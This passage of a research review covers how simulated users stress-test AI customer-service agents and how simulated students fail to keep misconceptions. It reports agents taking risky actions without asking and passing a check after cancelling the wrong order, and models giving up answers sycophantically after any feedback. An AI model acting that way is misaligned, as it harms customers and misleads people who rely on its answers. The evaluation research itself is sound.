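Shim and colleagues therefore asked nine annotators to compare pairs of conversations, one from each method, and choose which showed the behaviour more realistically. Three annotators judged each pair. The annotators preferred the modules about 70% of the time overall, and between 66.7% (for digressions) and 100% (for incomplete messages) of the time for single behaviours.

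This is good evidence that the modules act out the behaviours more convincingly than a prompt does, but weaker evidence that they resemble real customers, because none of the conversations came from people. Annotators who know they are looking for impatience may also favour the simulated user who shows more of it. People in the larger human comparison rarely put frustration into words, so a simulated customer who stays cynical after one outburst may convince an annotator even if few real customers behave that way.

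### Keeping the task solvable

If Dana Whitfield never says she wants to return the desk lamp, no agent can return it for her, so testers learn nothing about the agent when the conversation fails. The solvability requirement rules out such cases.

Shim and colleagues enforce it in three steps. They first split the customer's goal into separate pieces of information, such as the destination, the day and the number of travellers, and a tracker records which ones the simulated customer has given. If the customer tries to leave before giving them all, another module adds the missing ones to its message. A second check stops the customer from leaving while the agent still has something to do or is waiting for confirmation, since many conversations in the transcript audits failed that way. Finally, a model checks the finished conversation for missing pieces, and the researchers discard and rerun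 it until every piece is there.

The last step changed little, since only 37 of 1,230 sampled conversations (3.0%) failed the check. In 18 of these, the customer had said everything but the checker had missed it, for instance by not recognising "Wi-Fi" as a request for internet. In 10, the customer had left out a fallback request that would have sounded unnatural, typically because the first choice was available. The other 9 lacked background remarks, such as a new interest in gaming. No failure came from a customer forgetting a request, because the tracker had already corrected such omissions.

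The requirement makes failures easier to interpret, since the agent always had the information it needed, but it also excludes a whole class of human error. People do forget requests and leave too early, and users' own errors were the main cause of failure in the four-country study's tests with people. In Shim and colleagues' simulator, every customer eventually says everything, even those who write in fragments, so the success rates apply only to difficult customers who leave nothing out.

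### Searching for the user who does most harm

Whereas Shim and colleagues chose their four behaviours in advance, Xie and colleagues (October 2026) search for whatever behaviour causes a particular agent the most trouble. Their method, TIPER, starts with the benchmark's ordinary simulated user. A language model reads some of that user's conversations, picks out a habit that seems to expose a weakness, and rewrites the user's persona to strengthen it. If the agent then does worse, TIPER tests the new persona on a second set of tasks, and a judge model examines the failures. TIPER rejects the persona if too many failures happened because the user changed the goal, invented facts or otherwise broke the task. After several rounds, Xie and colleagues test the most damaging persona on tasks not used in the search.

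Without such a check, the search could succeed by finding users who make the task impossible. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from *τ-Trait*, another benchmark with scripted personalities, and found that in 28% of them the simulated user made errors that could ruin the task. For TIPER, human reviewers read 150 failed conversations that the automatic judge had accepted. They considered the task still valid in 148 and could identify an error by the agent in 143.

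The personas that survived lowered agents' success rates far more than the fixed behaviours did. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecom, from 86.7% to 76.7% in airline tasks and from 78.4% to 71.6% in retail. Across seven agents and four domains, the median fall was 22.9 points. In τ³-bench, the latest version of τ-bench, the most common habits among these users were giving little information, adding requests one at a time and doing only one step at a time. None of these habits involves anger or spelling, and all could pass for ordinary chat. The new personas scored higher than the standard simulated user in airline and retail tasks, though lower than people, on the User-Sim Index from the comparison with 451 people.

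The size of the effect depends heavily on the model that plays the user. Xie and colleagues developed their personas with GPT-5.4 as the customer, and GPT-5.4's success as the agent fell by 25.3 points with the telecom persona. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 played the same persona, it fell by only 4.3 or 4.9 points. Either the other models acted out the instructions less fully, or the original effect came partly from how GPT-5.4 in particular plays a customer. Xie and colleagues didn't measure how faithfully each model followed the persona, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

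### A user who waits to be asked

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) satisfies the solvability requirement with a simulated user who volunteers almost nothing. Its agents carry out errands across simulated versions of services such as email, calendars and messaging. In one task, the agent has to answer an email from the user's husband about moving a family dinner, but only the user knows what time would suit her. Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the user and gives the time if the agent asks. If the agent states a wrong time while it can still be changed, the user may correct it but doesn't have to.

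Shim and colleagues' tracker makes sure that every fact comes out before the conversation ends, so an agent that never asks a question can still receive all it needs. In MultiVerse, by contrast, an agent that guesses will usually fail, but the task remains solvable because the simulated user always answers a direct question. Human reviewers found that the simulated user had kept to its rules in 97 of 100 conversations.

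Many agents didn't ask the user for information they couldn't find. In the tasks that tested this skill, 29.5% of attempts ended without a reply from the user, and only 4.7% of those succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied at least once. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of its attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. These are current models, and their prompt told them to ask for anything they couldn't find, so this weakness remains even though fragments and digressions no longer cause trouble.

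The passive user also restores some of the realism that a helpful one removes. Unlike the scripted Dana, a passive user might not correct the agent when it chooses the wrong lamp, and many customers wouldn't either. The agent could still avoid the mistake by asking which lamp she means before it acts. Xie and colleagues' search produced a similar habit by itself. Some of its personas left the agent's assumptions uncorrected, and agents facing them often trusted what the user said without checking it.

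### From a stress test to a forecast

All of these experiments are stress tests. A forecast also needs the prevalence of the behaviour, or how common it is among real users. If p is the share of users who write incomplete messages and the rest are cooperative, Qwen3-30b-a3b's expected success on MultiWOZ is

expected success = (1 − p) × 48.3% + p × 26.1%

If a tenth of users write that way, the result is 46.1%, barely below the rate with cooperative users. If half do, it is 37.2%, or about 41% with the longer limit of 50 steps. The same stress test result could therefore mean a minor or a serious problem for the developer, depending on the share of users who write that way, which none of these studies measured.

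In the comparison with 451 people, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, but this share of messages can't be used for p, which is a share of users. Most of those short messages were probably spread among people who also wrote full sentences, while Shim and colleagues' user writes in fragments throughout. A short message can also be a complete answer, such as a "yes" in reply to a clear question. To estimate p, someone would have to go through records of real customers and count those who write the way the simulator does.

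For impatience, p depends on the agent as well as the customers. Shim and colleagues' simulated user loses patience when the agent fails or takes too long, so a better agent would meet fewer angry people. The forecast would need an estimate of how often this particular agent makes customers lose patience.

How common each behaviour is can also decide which agent a developer should choose. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3b, on successful MultiWOZ conversations. When trained only on cooperative users, it succeeded 91.6% of the time with cooperative users, 73.0% with incomplete messages and 61.2% with unavailable requests. Replacing 60% of the training conversations with an even mix of the four difficult behaviours raised these figures to 93.5%, 78.4% and 85.7%. A third version, trained on twice as many incomplete messages as the second, reached 82.3% on those but 91.6% with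 cooperative users. If these small differences are real and all users either cooperate or write incomplete messages, the third version is better than the second only when more than about a third of users write incomplete messages.

The formula leaves out customers who never supply what the agent needs. If they made up 5% of the total, the forecast of 46.1% would drop to 43.8%. The formula also assumes that the 48.3% success rate with simulated cooperative users would hold for cooperative people, but the experiments with human participants give good reason to doubt this.

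The effect of impatience also depends on what counts as failure. In an early trial on τ-bench, Shim and colleagues let the agent hand a conversation over to human staff. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative users and in 87 of 240 with impatient ones. The researchers removed the handover option because agents used it so often that it hid how they would have coped without it. Removing it makes the stress test more informative, but a company whose agent can transfer calls would see impatience mainly as extra work for its staff.

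## Scripted wrong information and changes of goal

Making a simulated customer give wrong information is harder than cutting its messages in half, which a program can do regardless of their meaning. The designer has to choose which detail to change and make sure that the change would mislead an agent that accepts what the customer says.

### Four families of faulty request

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts faulty requests into four families. It draws on theories of communication such as Paul Grice's, in which people expect each other to be relevant, truthful, clear and sufficiently informative. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same families in a successor benchmark, Drift-Bench++, released in September 2026. The first example below is an invented message from Dana Whitfield, and the others come from Drift-Bench++.

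| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The message hides what the user wants done | "My new desk lamp is far too bright for my room", with no request to return it |
| Premise | The request rests on a false assumption | A shopper assumes the shop has no suitable wide-leg jeans and asks for straight-leg ones |
| Parameter | A necessary detail is missing or buried among irrelevant ones | A shopper with a $20 limit asks for "options that fit my budget" |
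| Expression | The wording is vague or has several meanings | A traveller with two bookings asks to cancel "my reservations for that trip" |

The families describe what is wrong with a message but not whether a slip or a false belief caused it. A script that contains only the faulty message therefore doesn't specify how the user should react when the agent questions it.

Bao and colleagues tested agents on operating systems, databases and web services, and reported that faulty requests lowered performance by about 40%. In 70% of cases, the agents took a risky action when they should have asked first. Letting them ask questions improved results with operating systems and databases, where an agent can inspect the environment itself, but worsened them with web services.

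### Checking that a mistake has the intended effect

In the original Drift-Bench, a language model writes the faulty requests. A model instructed to leave out the price may mention it anyway, or may leave out something that makes no difference, so Zhang and colleagues put every request through three checks.

They first break the customer's true request into separate conditions. In one task from WebShop, a simulated online shop, the customer wants black wide-leg jeans with a regular fit and tummy control, in size 3X-Large, for under $20. A model then writes a version of the request that leaves out the price limit.

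Two judge models each compare this message with the true request to identify what has changed, and both must report that the price limit is missing. Next, a program searches the text to confirm that the other conditions are there and the $20 isn't. Finally, the benchmark carries out both requests literally. 14 purchases satisfy the true request and 25 satisfy the one without a price limit. Leaving out a condition should allow more purchases, so the message passes.

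When a simulated user gives a wrong value, the outcome of following the message literally only has to differ from the outcome of fulfilling the true request. If Dana wants to return the desk lamp but gives the floor lamp's order number, an agent that takes her message literally will return the floor lamp instead. A long digression must leave the outcome unchanged, since it has no bearing on what she wants.

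The checks rejected 31% of candidate requests in WebShop, 47% in τ²-Bench's retail tasks and 48% in its airline tasks. Some of these may have been good requests on which the judges disagreed. Even so, a designer who asks a model for a particular mistake and uses the output unchecked could end up with many requests that don't contain it. The checks also aren't fully independent, because one of the two judges, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, also writes the requests.

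The checks keep only clear mistakes that affect the outcome. A request fails the first check if it is so muddled that two readers disagree about what is wrong with it, although real agents have to deal with such requests. The last check removes wrong details that make no difference to the outcome. This selection is sensible for a stress test, but the resulting collection can't represent the mistakes people make.

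Unplanned mistakes can still get through. In one retail conversation that Zhang and colleagues publish, the scripted fault is an irrelevant demand for a certified fabric tag, but the opening message also describes a desk lamp as a linen pillow and drops a digit from its item number. They call these natural imperfections, and they look like something a person might write. But nobody scripted them, and the text check should catch a missing value, so the wrong item number is a simulator error that the check seems to have missed.

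### Why a program decides what the user reveals

In the original Drift-Bench, a language model that knows both the true and the faulty request answers the agent's questions. Drift-Bench++ gives the model much less freedom. A state machine, a program with fixed rules about what can happen next in the conversation, records what the customer wants, what they have said and how much patience they have left. When the agent asks a question, the model identifies which condition the question concerns, the state machine determines whether the customer answers, and the model writes the reply.

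One reason for this division is that a helpful model might reveal the correction before the agent asks for it. Another is that, without fixed rules, it would be hard to know whether one agent beat another by asking better questions or by getting a more talkative customer.

Every customer also has limited patience, normally 10 units. A question from the agent uses up 2 units and a rejected solution uses up 4. When the customer's patience runs out, the agent must submit its best guess. To keep the task solvable, the program makes even a reluctant customer answer if the agent asks about the same condition twice in a row or four times in total.

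The program doesn't fully prevent leaks, because the prompt for each reply contains the customer's complete list of wishes. The undisclosed ones are marked as private, with an instruction not to mention them, but the model can mention them anyway. A separate check records what each message reveals, so leaks at least show up in the results.

The benchmark executes the agent's solution and compares the outcome with what the customer wants, and the simulated customer accepts or rejects the solution based on that comparison. This stops an agreeable model from approving a wrong purchase, but it also means the customer never overlooks a mistake. An agent that wrongly returns the floor lamp is told immediately that something is wrong and may get another chance. A real customer might thank the agent and notice the mistake only when the refund arrives.

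The customer's list contains only true wishes, so the scripted mistake appears only in the opening message. When the agent asks about the order number, Dana gives the right one, as a person would after a typo. Someone who sincerely believed the wrong number would repeat it. To cover this case, BASIS instructs its simulated users to hold on to a false belief. The test then depends on whether the model can keep up that belief, which studies of simulated students examine more directly.

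### Three ways to trigger a change of goal

The simplest trigger is a schedule, where the user revises the request at a fixed point in the conversation, whatever the agent has done so far. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turns single-message tasks into conversations in which the user reveals and revises the request over several turns. Zhang and colleagues class this as a scheduled change. Every agent faces the change at the same point, but it can come at an odd moment. For example, Dana might ask for an exchange just after the agent has completed her return.

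*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) mostly ties changes of goal to progress in the conversation. Each of its 315 banking, airline and retail tasks has an ordered list of goals. The simulated user moves to the next goal after a helpful step by the agent, when the agent asks whether there is anything else, or after four messages about the same goal. In one banking task, the customer asks the agent to unlock a card and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge.

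Customers in AgentChangeBench often announce their new goal. In the banking example, the customer still wants the old one too, so the agent should both unlock the card and file the dispute. This is closer to a second request than to a change of mind. It tests whether the agent responds to the new goal, but not whether it abandons a plan the customer no longer wants.

Rana and colleagues count the agent as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it doesn't achieve the goal. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 on new airline tasks, where GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Yet Claude had a higher overall task score than GPT-4o, 69.9% compared with 59.5%, so acknowledging a change and dealing with it are evidently different skills. The paper also reports recovery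 by type of user, but its table and text contradict each other, giving 58.5% and 90.7% for one persona, so readers can't tell from these figures which users are harder to follow.

In Drift-Bench++, customers change their minds without announcing it. For each task, Zhang and colleagues prepared alternative requests that the benchmark can execute. A customer who wants black jeans may add a condition (faux fur), drop one (the size), replace one (grey for black) or move to a different task altogether. When the customer's patience reaches a preset level, a change happens with a probability of 0.6. The agent can also prompt a change by asking about something the customer might reconsider.

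For the customer used in the main experiments, the preset level is a full budget of patience, so a change is possible from the very start. If the agent proposes a solution without asking anything, this customer has a 60% chance of changing the goal before judging it. If the agent asks a question first, the customer answers according to the old goal and may change it immediately afterwards. A question on a relevant subject has a 20% chance of prompting a change, and if it doesn't, the 60% chance still applies. The total is then

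0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%

Zhang and colleagues limit the number of changes so that agents that ask more questions won't face more changes. The limit sets the same maximum for every agent, but by this calculation, agents that ask more questions still face a change somewhat more often.

In a published airline conversation, the traveller drops one of two cancellations before anyone has spoken. A change of goal this early is hard to distinguish from wrong information, because the agent has a message that describes one thing and a customer who wants another.

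Later changes can be strange too. In the conversation about the misdescribed lamp, the agent asks the customer to double-check the item. The customer then wants to exchange an espresso machine and a laptop from another order. After two more messages from the agent, the customer goes back to the lamp but wants a different replacement. Each request is valid in the database, but few customers seem likely to move between them this way.

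### What mistakes and changes cost the agent

The main experiments use DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. In the table, an agent that can ask is one with a simple instruction to question the customer when it is unsure what they want. The retail and airline figures are success rates in per cent, and the WebShop figures are average scores that include partial credit.

| Tasks | Agent can ask | One fault, fixed goal | One fault, changing goal | Four faults, changing goal |
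|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | No | 61.6 | 52.5 | 36.7 |
| WebShop | Yes | 62.5 | 54.8 | 50.4 |
| τ²-Bench retail | No | 73.4 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| τ²-Bench retail | Yes | 86.9 | 67.6 | 70.4 |
| τ²-Bench airline | No | 56.9 | 46.6 | 6.8 |
| τ²-Bench airline | Yes | 62.5 | 55.3 | 46.5 |

With one fault and a changing goal, asking raised retail success from 49.9% to 67.6%. This gain is much larger than the variation of about 2 points between the three runs. The airline gain of 8.7 points is less certain, because those runs varied by about 4 points. Asking also improved results on all three sets of tasks for each of the four other models that Zhang and colleagues tested as agents. GPT-5.5, for example, went from 48.9% to 68.8% in retail.

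An agent can succeed half the time without asking anything when the request is faulty, partly because some faults, such as digressions, don't alter the request, and partly because the agent can look up some facts for itself. It also learns from rejections, because the customer always notices a wrong solution and, about 30% of the time, explains what is wrong. Less attentive customers would give the agent fewer chances to recover, which would presumably lower its success rate.

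When goals changed, the retail agent lost 23.5 points without questions and 19.3 with them. The losses were 10.3 and 7.2 points in the airline tasks, and 9.1 and 7.7 in WebShop. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more elaborate agent that keeps notes on the customer's wishes, checks its solution against them and learns from earlier conversations. It lost 15.0 points in retail, 3.7 in the airline tasks and 4.7 in WebShop.

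The retail losses might have been larger under τ²-Bench's usual exact check of the database. That check would be too strict after a goal change, because the agent may already have done something it can't undo. In those conversations, Drift-Bench++ checks only whether the agent took the actions needed for the current goal. An agent can therefore pass if it cancels one order, learns that the customer wanted a different one cancelled, and cancels that too, even though the customer has lost both orders.

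Combining four faults affected the two customer-service domains very differently. When agents asked no questions, airline success fell from 46.6% to 6.8%, while retail success hardly changed. Asking questions restored airline success to 46.5%, so most of the drop came from missing information that the customer would have supplied on request. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the domains differed. The choice of tasks could be part of the reason, because the benchmark drops combinations of faults that fail its checks, and the single-fault airline requests come from only 40 underlying tasks.

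When an agent fails after a goal change, the benchmark also tests whether its final solution would have satisfied the previous goal. In retail, it would have done so in 65.6% of these failures without questions and in 72.0% with them. The success rate counts these cases as failures, but if Dana asks for a return and then decides on an exchange without saying so, most people would say that an agent that made the return had done its job. An agent can avoid such failures by confirming the request just before it acts, and the benchmark rewards this. But a developer who reads the score as a measure of how often the agent misunderstands customers will blame the agent for changes that nobody told it about.

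### Five personas that judges can tell apart

Zhang and colleagues use five customer personas adapted from a questionnaire about how people make decisions. The program enforces most of the differences between the personas. The last column gives retail success when there is one fault, the goal changes and the agent can ask questions.

| Persona | Facts revealed per answer | Refuses to answer | Patience | Explains a rejection | Retail success |
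|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0% | 10 | 30% | 67.6% |
| Dependent | 2 | 0% | 12 | 60% | 77.3% |
| Intuitive | 1 | 10% | 9 | 30% | 58.8% |
| Spontaneous | 1 | 5% | 7 | 40% | 48.7% |
| Avoidant | 1 | 50% | 8 | 10% | 41.3% |

The same agent on the same tasks did 36 points better with dependent customers than with avoidant ones, about twice the gain from asking. The main results use only the rational customer. If all five personas were equally common, the retail success rate would be 58.7% instead of 67.6%. Nobody knows the right proportions, and Zhang and colleagues say the personas are stress-test conditions, not estimates of how common such people are.

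As a check on the personas, two language models were given the first eight messages from a simulated customer, without the opening request, and had to pick which of five descriptions fitted. They were right far more often than the 20% expected from guessing. They also usually judged correctly whether two conversations on different tasks came from the same persona.

These results show that the personas differ from one another and stay in character, without which the last column of the table would mean little. But none of the messages came from people, so the test can't show whether anyone behaves like the avoidant customer, who refuses half of all reasonable questions. Exaggerated personas may even do better on this kind of test than realistic ones, since real people are less consistent and harder to sort into five types.

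### What the production records confirm

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the same problems in real use. They analysed 16,596 sessions from an unnamed agent platform, collected over ten weeks, each with at least two user messages. The platform's users delegate long tasks that involve files, browsers and other tools, a setting quite different from a shop's help desk. The researchers used two language models to judge whether a later message repaired, revised or changed the original request and, if so, which type of fault or goal change it involved.

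Among the sessions on which the judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user had asked for and what they wanted. The mismatches included all four families of fault and all four kinds of goal change. This is useful evidence that the scripted problems exist outside the benchmark. Many simulated personalities are supported only by theory, which is far weaker evidence.

The percentage leaves out sessions on which the judges disagreed, which probably include many of the unclear ones. It also leaves out single-message sessions, where the user had no opportunity to correct anything. The share among all users could therefore be higher or lower.

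Even so, it gives a rough idea of how far the benchmark is from ordinary use. Every Drift-Bench++ task begins with a faulty request, and 60–68% of its rational customers change their goal. In the production sessions, faults and goal changes together account for 23.7%, so visible goal changes alone can't exceed that. The 0.6 setting makes changes frequent enough to study, but it isn't an estimate of how often real customers change their minds.

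The mix of problems is also a design choice. When a goal change is due and the task allows all four kinds, the program adds a condition 25% of the time, drops one 25% of the time, replaces one 30% of the time and moves to a different task 20% of the time. The mix of faults depends on which candidate requests pass the three checks, since the benchmark tries every applicable type on every task. Finding examples of each category in production doesn't validate these proportions, because a fault would count as present whether it made up 1% or 50% of real mismatches.

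Misaligned sessions also needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than the clean sessions that Zhang and colleagues matched with them. Misunderstandings may well cause both, but a difficult task can also lead to a vague request, many tool calls and a poor result. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much of the difference came from the misunderstandings.

A more basic problem is that the judges sorted the sessions into the benchmark's existing categories. If a user made some other kind of error, a judge could force it into the nearest category or treat the session as error-free. If the two judges disagreed, the session dropped out of the analysis. None of these outcomes would reveal a missing category, so the results would have supported the taxonomy even if it left out many common errors.

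The method also relies on a later message from the user to show that something was wrong. If a customer approves the return of the wrong lamp and leaves satisfied, the record contains no correction and the session appears error-free. The same happens when a customer forgets a second request, or gives up and phones the shop. People who played the customer in the experiments made some of these errors, but the simulated users in Drift-Bench++ never approve a wrong result.

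To find the missing categories, people would have to read a random sample of sessions, including those that seem to have gone well, and describe what the user got wrong without working from a list. Möller and colleagues derived their classes of error from transcripts in much this way. Researchers could then count how many of the errors fit the four families. Outsiders can't do this with the production sessions because company policy prevents their release.

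## Mistakes that come from not knowing, studied in simulated students

The best evidence on whether language models can maintain a false belief under questioning comes from education, where researchers simulate pupils to train teachers and test AI tutors. Researchers can compare a simulated error with the one a real learner made on the same question, because course software stores failed attempts at exercises, teachers have catalogued the misconceptions behind common wrong answers, and some platforms release whole tutoring chats. The comparison is harder with a shop's chat logs, which seldom show what the customer believed.

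Many of these errors are mistakes in Reason's sense, because the pupil carries out a faulty plan correctly. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one will work out 82 − 25 as 63.

### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe a competence paradox: researchers ask language models trained to be capable, helpful and quick to correct themselves to play someone who knows very little. A model playing a pupil who has never learned to borrow in subtraction still knows the correct method and cannot "unknow" it. Its training to be helpful also pushes it toward the right answer, since that is usually the most helpful reply to a teacher's question.

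Older simulated students avoided the problem because programmers built them from explicit rules. A program that contains only the faulty subtraction rule will always answer 63. But such programs took a lot of work to build and were poorly suited to open-ended subjects.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a simulated learner should apply its misconception wherever relevant, make errors that follow from what it supposedly doesn't know, and otherwise perform at its assumed level. For example, a pupil with a misconception about borrowing should get 71 − 38 wrong but 58 − 23 right, because the second problem needs no borrowing. This pattern should hold throughout a conversation.

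Leading models can simulate a student's misconception in a single answer. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) told 13 models to answer 60 questions about short Python programs as a student with a given misconception would. In one program, an "and" condition checks that a list isn't empty before looking at its first item. A student who thinks Python always evaluates both halves of the condition will expect an error, although the program runs normally. Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that fitted the misconception 96.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.0%.

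Models specialised for programming did worse at this. Qwen3-coder gave the expected wrong answer only 45.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the general Qwen3 model of the same size. Qwen3-coder's reasoning began with the misconception and then switched to solving the problem. The test made the task easier by telling every model which belief to hold and letting it pick the wrong answer from a list, and the answers were not challenged afterwards.

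### Missing the errors that real pupils made

Simulated pupils do much worse when they have to continue a real tutoring chat. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models the chat up to a certain point and had them write the pupil's next message. Where the real pupil had made an error, prompted models made the same one only about 1–3% of the time. Smaller models fine-tuned on real chats did so 5–8% of the time.

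This is a strict test, since two pupils with the same gap in knowledge can make different errors. *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether simulated pupils made any error at all in the messages where real pupils had. The prompted pupils, played by Qwen3.5-397B, made none in 82–93% of these messages. In one chat, the tutor asked the pupil to multiply out 3(n − 4). The real pupil wrote 3n − 4, while all four prompted versions gave the correct answer, 3n − 12.

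Simulated pupils can do worse than real ones as well as better. On a Brazilian science exam, the weakest third of real students answered 22% of questions correctly, while their simulated versions answered 78–83% correctly. On Chinese primary-school maths questions, real pupils averaged 83% and simulated ones about 50%. In both cases, the simulated versions of weak and strong pupils scored almost the same. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to competence leakage, meaning that the model's own knowledge affects the simulated pupils' answers. That explains the exam result but not why the simulated primary-school pupils did worse than real ones. They also give a broader explanation, that the model and prompt set the level of ability almost regardless of the learner being simulated.

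Overall agreement with real pupils can hide missing errors, because most messages in a tutoring chat contain no errors. Jiang and colleagues tested their system, described below, without the step that predicts the learner's next error. Its agreement with pupils on whether each message was correct, incorrect or neither rose from 0.66 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the share of real errors it reproduced fell from 31.5% to 9.9%. A simulated customer could also match people better on average while reproducing far fewer of their mistakes.

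### Knowledge that slips out in conversation

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils in longer conversations. Human teachers had used them to practise lessons on addition, subtraction with borrowing, and identifying a mystery substance. Each pupil had a profile of what it knew and which misconceptions it had to keep. The 130 transcripts contained 3,339 messages from simulated pupils, and human annotators had already marked where these did not fit the pupil's profile.

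The simulated pupil showed knowledge it should have lacked in 66.9% of the violations in the subtraction lesson, 55.4% in the science lesson and 36.5% in the addition lesson. In 8–12% of violations, the pupil was too self-aware, for instance when it recognised its own misconception or learned from the teacher despite instructions to stay the same.

These percentages describe the kinds of violation. They don't measure how often simulated pupils commit them, because Xu and colleagues included only transcripts with at least one violation.

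They then returned to moments in the subtraction and science lessons where GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much competence, and tested whether it would do so again. When the model received only the teacher's last question, it broke the profile in 61.7% of the subtraction trials and 21.6% of the science trials. With the earlier conversation in its prompt, the rates rose to 90.0% and 47.1%. When the model generated its side of the conversation afresh, they were 70.0% and 33.3%.

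The selection of cases probably exaggerates this difference, because every case came from a conversation in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed. But most of the other models tested also broke the profile more often when they had a conversation to continue. So a simulator that passes a test with single questions may still fail in a conversation.

More capable models generally did better, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly less often on single questions and slightly more often in conversations. These small differences are weak evidence, because human reviewers agreed with the automatic judges' majority on only 81% of the responses they checked.

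### Misconceptions that disappear when challenged

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether a simulated pupil changes its answer for the right reason. Seven open models played a pupil who had just given a wrong answer, such as 63 for 82 − 25. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback:

- targeted feedback, which addressed the misconception behind the answer, here the need to borrow
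- misaligned feedback, which addressed a different misconception from the same area of maths
- generic feedback, which indicated only that the answer was wrong

Do and colleagues reason that a pupil with a real misconception should correct the answer mainly after targeted feedback. If T, M and G are the shares of answers corrected after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, their measure is

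selective flip score = T − (M + G) / 2

A pupil who changed only after targeted feedback would score 1, and one who reacted equally to all three kinds would score 0. The table shows results for four of the models on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
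| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

GPT-OSS 120B corrected itself almost as often when the teacher explained nothing as when the teacher explained exactly what was wrong. If it played the pupil in a test of AI tutors, a tutor with excellent explanations would score only about 3 points higher than one that just said "wrong, try again".

Do and colleagues conclude that the models treat any sign of correction as a cue to drop the misconception and solve the problem themselves. In one example, Qwen3-80B-Thinking received misaligned feedback but corrected its answer by reasoning that absolute values cannot be negative. Only the targeted feedback mentions that point, so the model must have supplied it from its own knowledge.

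Simulated pupils can give up a misconception too easily, and this is hard to spot in a transcript. They usually engaged with the feedback and explained the correction rather than just agreeing with the teacher, so they looked as if they had learned something. Having the model explain its wrong answer first didn't solve the problem. Several models gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it after the teacher's reply.

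Stronger problem-solvers had lower scores, partly because Do and colleagues measure problem-solving ability by G, and the score formula subtracts half of G. The comparison between targeted and misaligned feedback doesn't have this weakness, and the difference was never more than 7 points.

The experiment doesn't show how much these models differ from real pupils, because no pupils took part. A pupil who makes a careless slip may well correct it after hearing only that the answer is wrong, so real pupils would probably score below 1. The models also had only their wrong answer, not the misconception behind it, so they had less information about the error than the models in Yeltekin and Bauer's test. Leading models given a clearly described misconception might be less likely to change their answers after irrelevant feedback.

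### Java errors that look human one at a time

A single simulated error can be convincing even if the full set of simulated errors is unlike what students produce. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared programs generated by five models with 74,080 different faulty programs that university students had submitted for 37 exercises. The models had to write programs that ran but contained exactly one logical error.

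To measure variety, Keramati and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn the structure of one generated program into that of another. To measure how well the errors matched students', they calculated the same distance from each generated program to the most similar student program. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the most varied errors, with an average distance of 72.6 between its programs, but those programs were 87.4 from the nearest student program. With its best prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 produced less variety (46.9) but came much closer to students' work (16.4). Errors on harder exercises were generally more varied and less like students' errors.

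The distance to the nearest student program does not reflect how common each error is, so a simulator could score well by repeating one error that a single student made. Keramati and colleagues therefore also had two annotators classify 205 student programs and 196 from Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing which were which.

| Main error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
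| Boundary error, such as being off by one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood problem or method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Wrong use of a built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable used in the wrong scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The annotators thought students had written 83.7% of the generated programs. They rated the generated errors as more plausible than the real ones, 4.27 compared with 3.78 out of 5. Real students' work was messier, and the annotators tended to find a single, clear error more believable. But more than two-thirds of the generated errors were faulty conditions or boundary errors, compared with 37% of students' errors.

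Some of this tidiness comes from the instruction to include exactly one error. The 83.7% figure is also hard to interpret, because Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the annotators recognised students' programs as human. If the annotators guessed "student" most of the time, they would have misclassified most of the generated programs. Benchmark designers who ask people whether a simulated customer seems realistic face the same problem. Reviewers may prefer a customer with one clear misunderstanding to one who has the wrong order number, misremembers the returns policy and asks for two things at once.

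### Simulators that err more like pupils

Some newer methods reproduce pupils' errors better, though in different respects. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) presents MISTAKE, a method that trains models on errors tied to misconceptions. A model proposes a wrong answer to a maths question and infers a misconception that could have caused it. It then answers the question again as a pupil with that misconception. If it reaches the same wrong answer, the example is given more weight in training.

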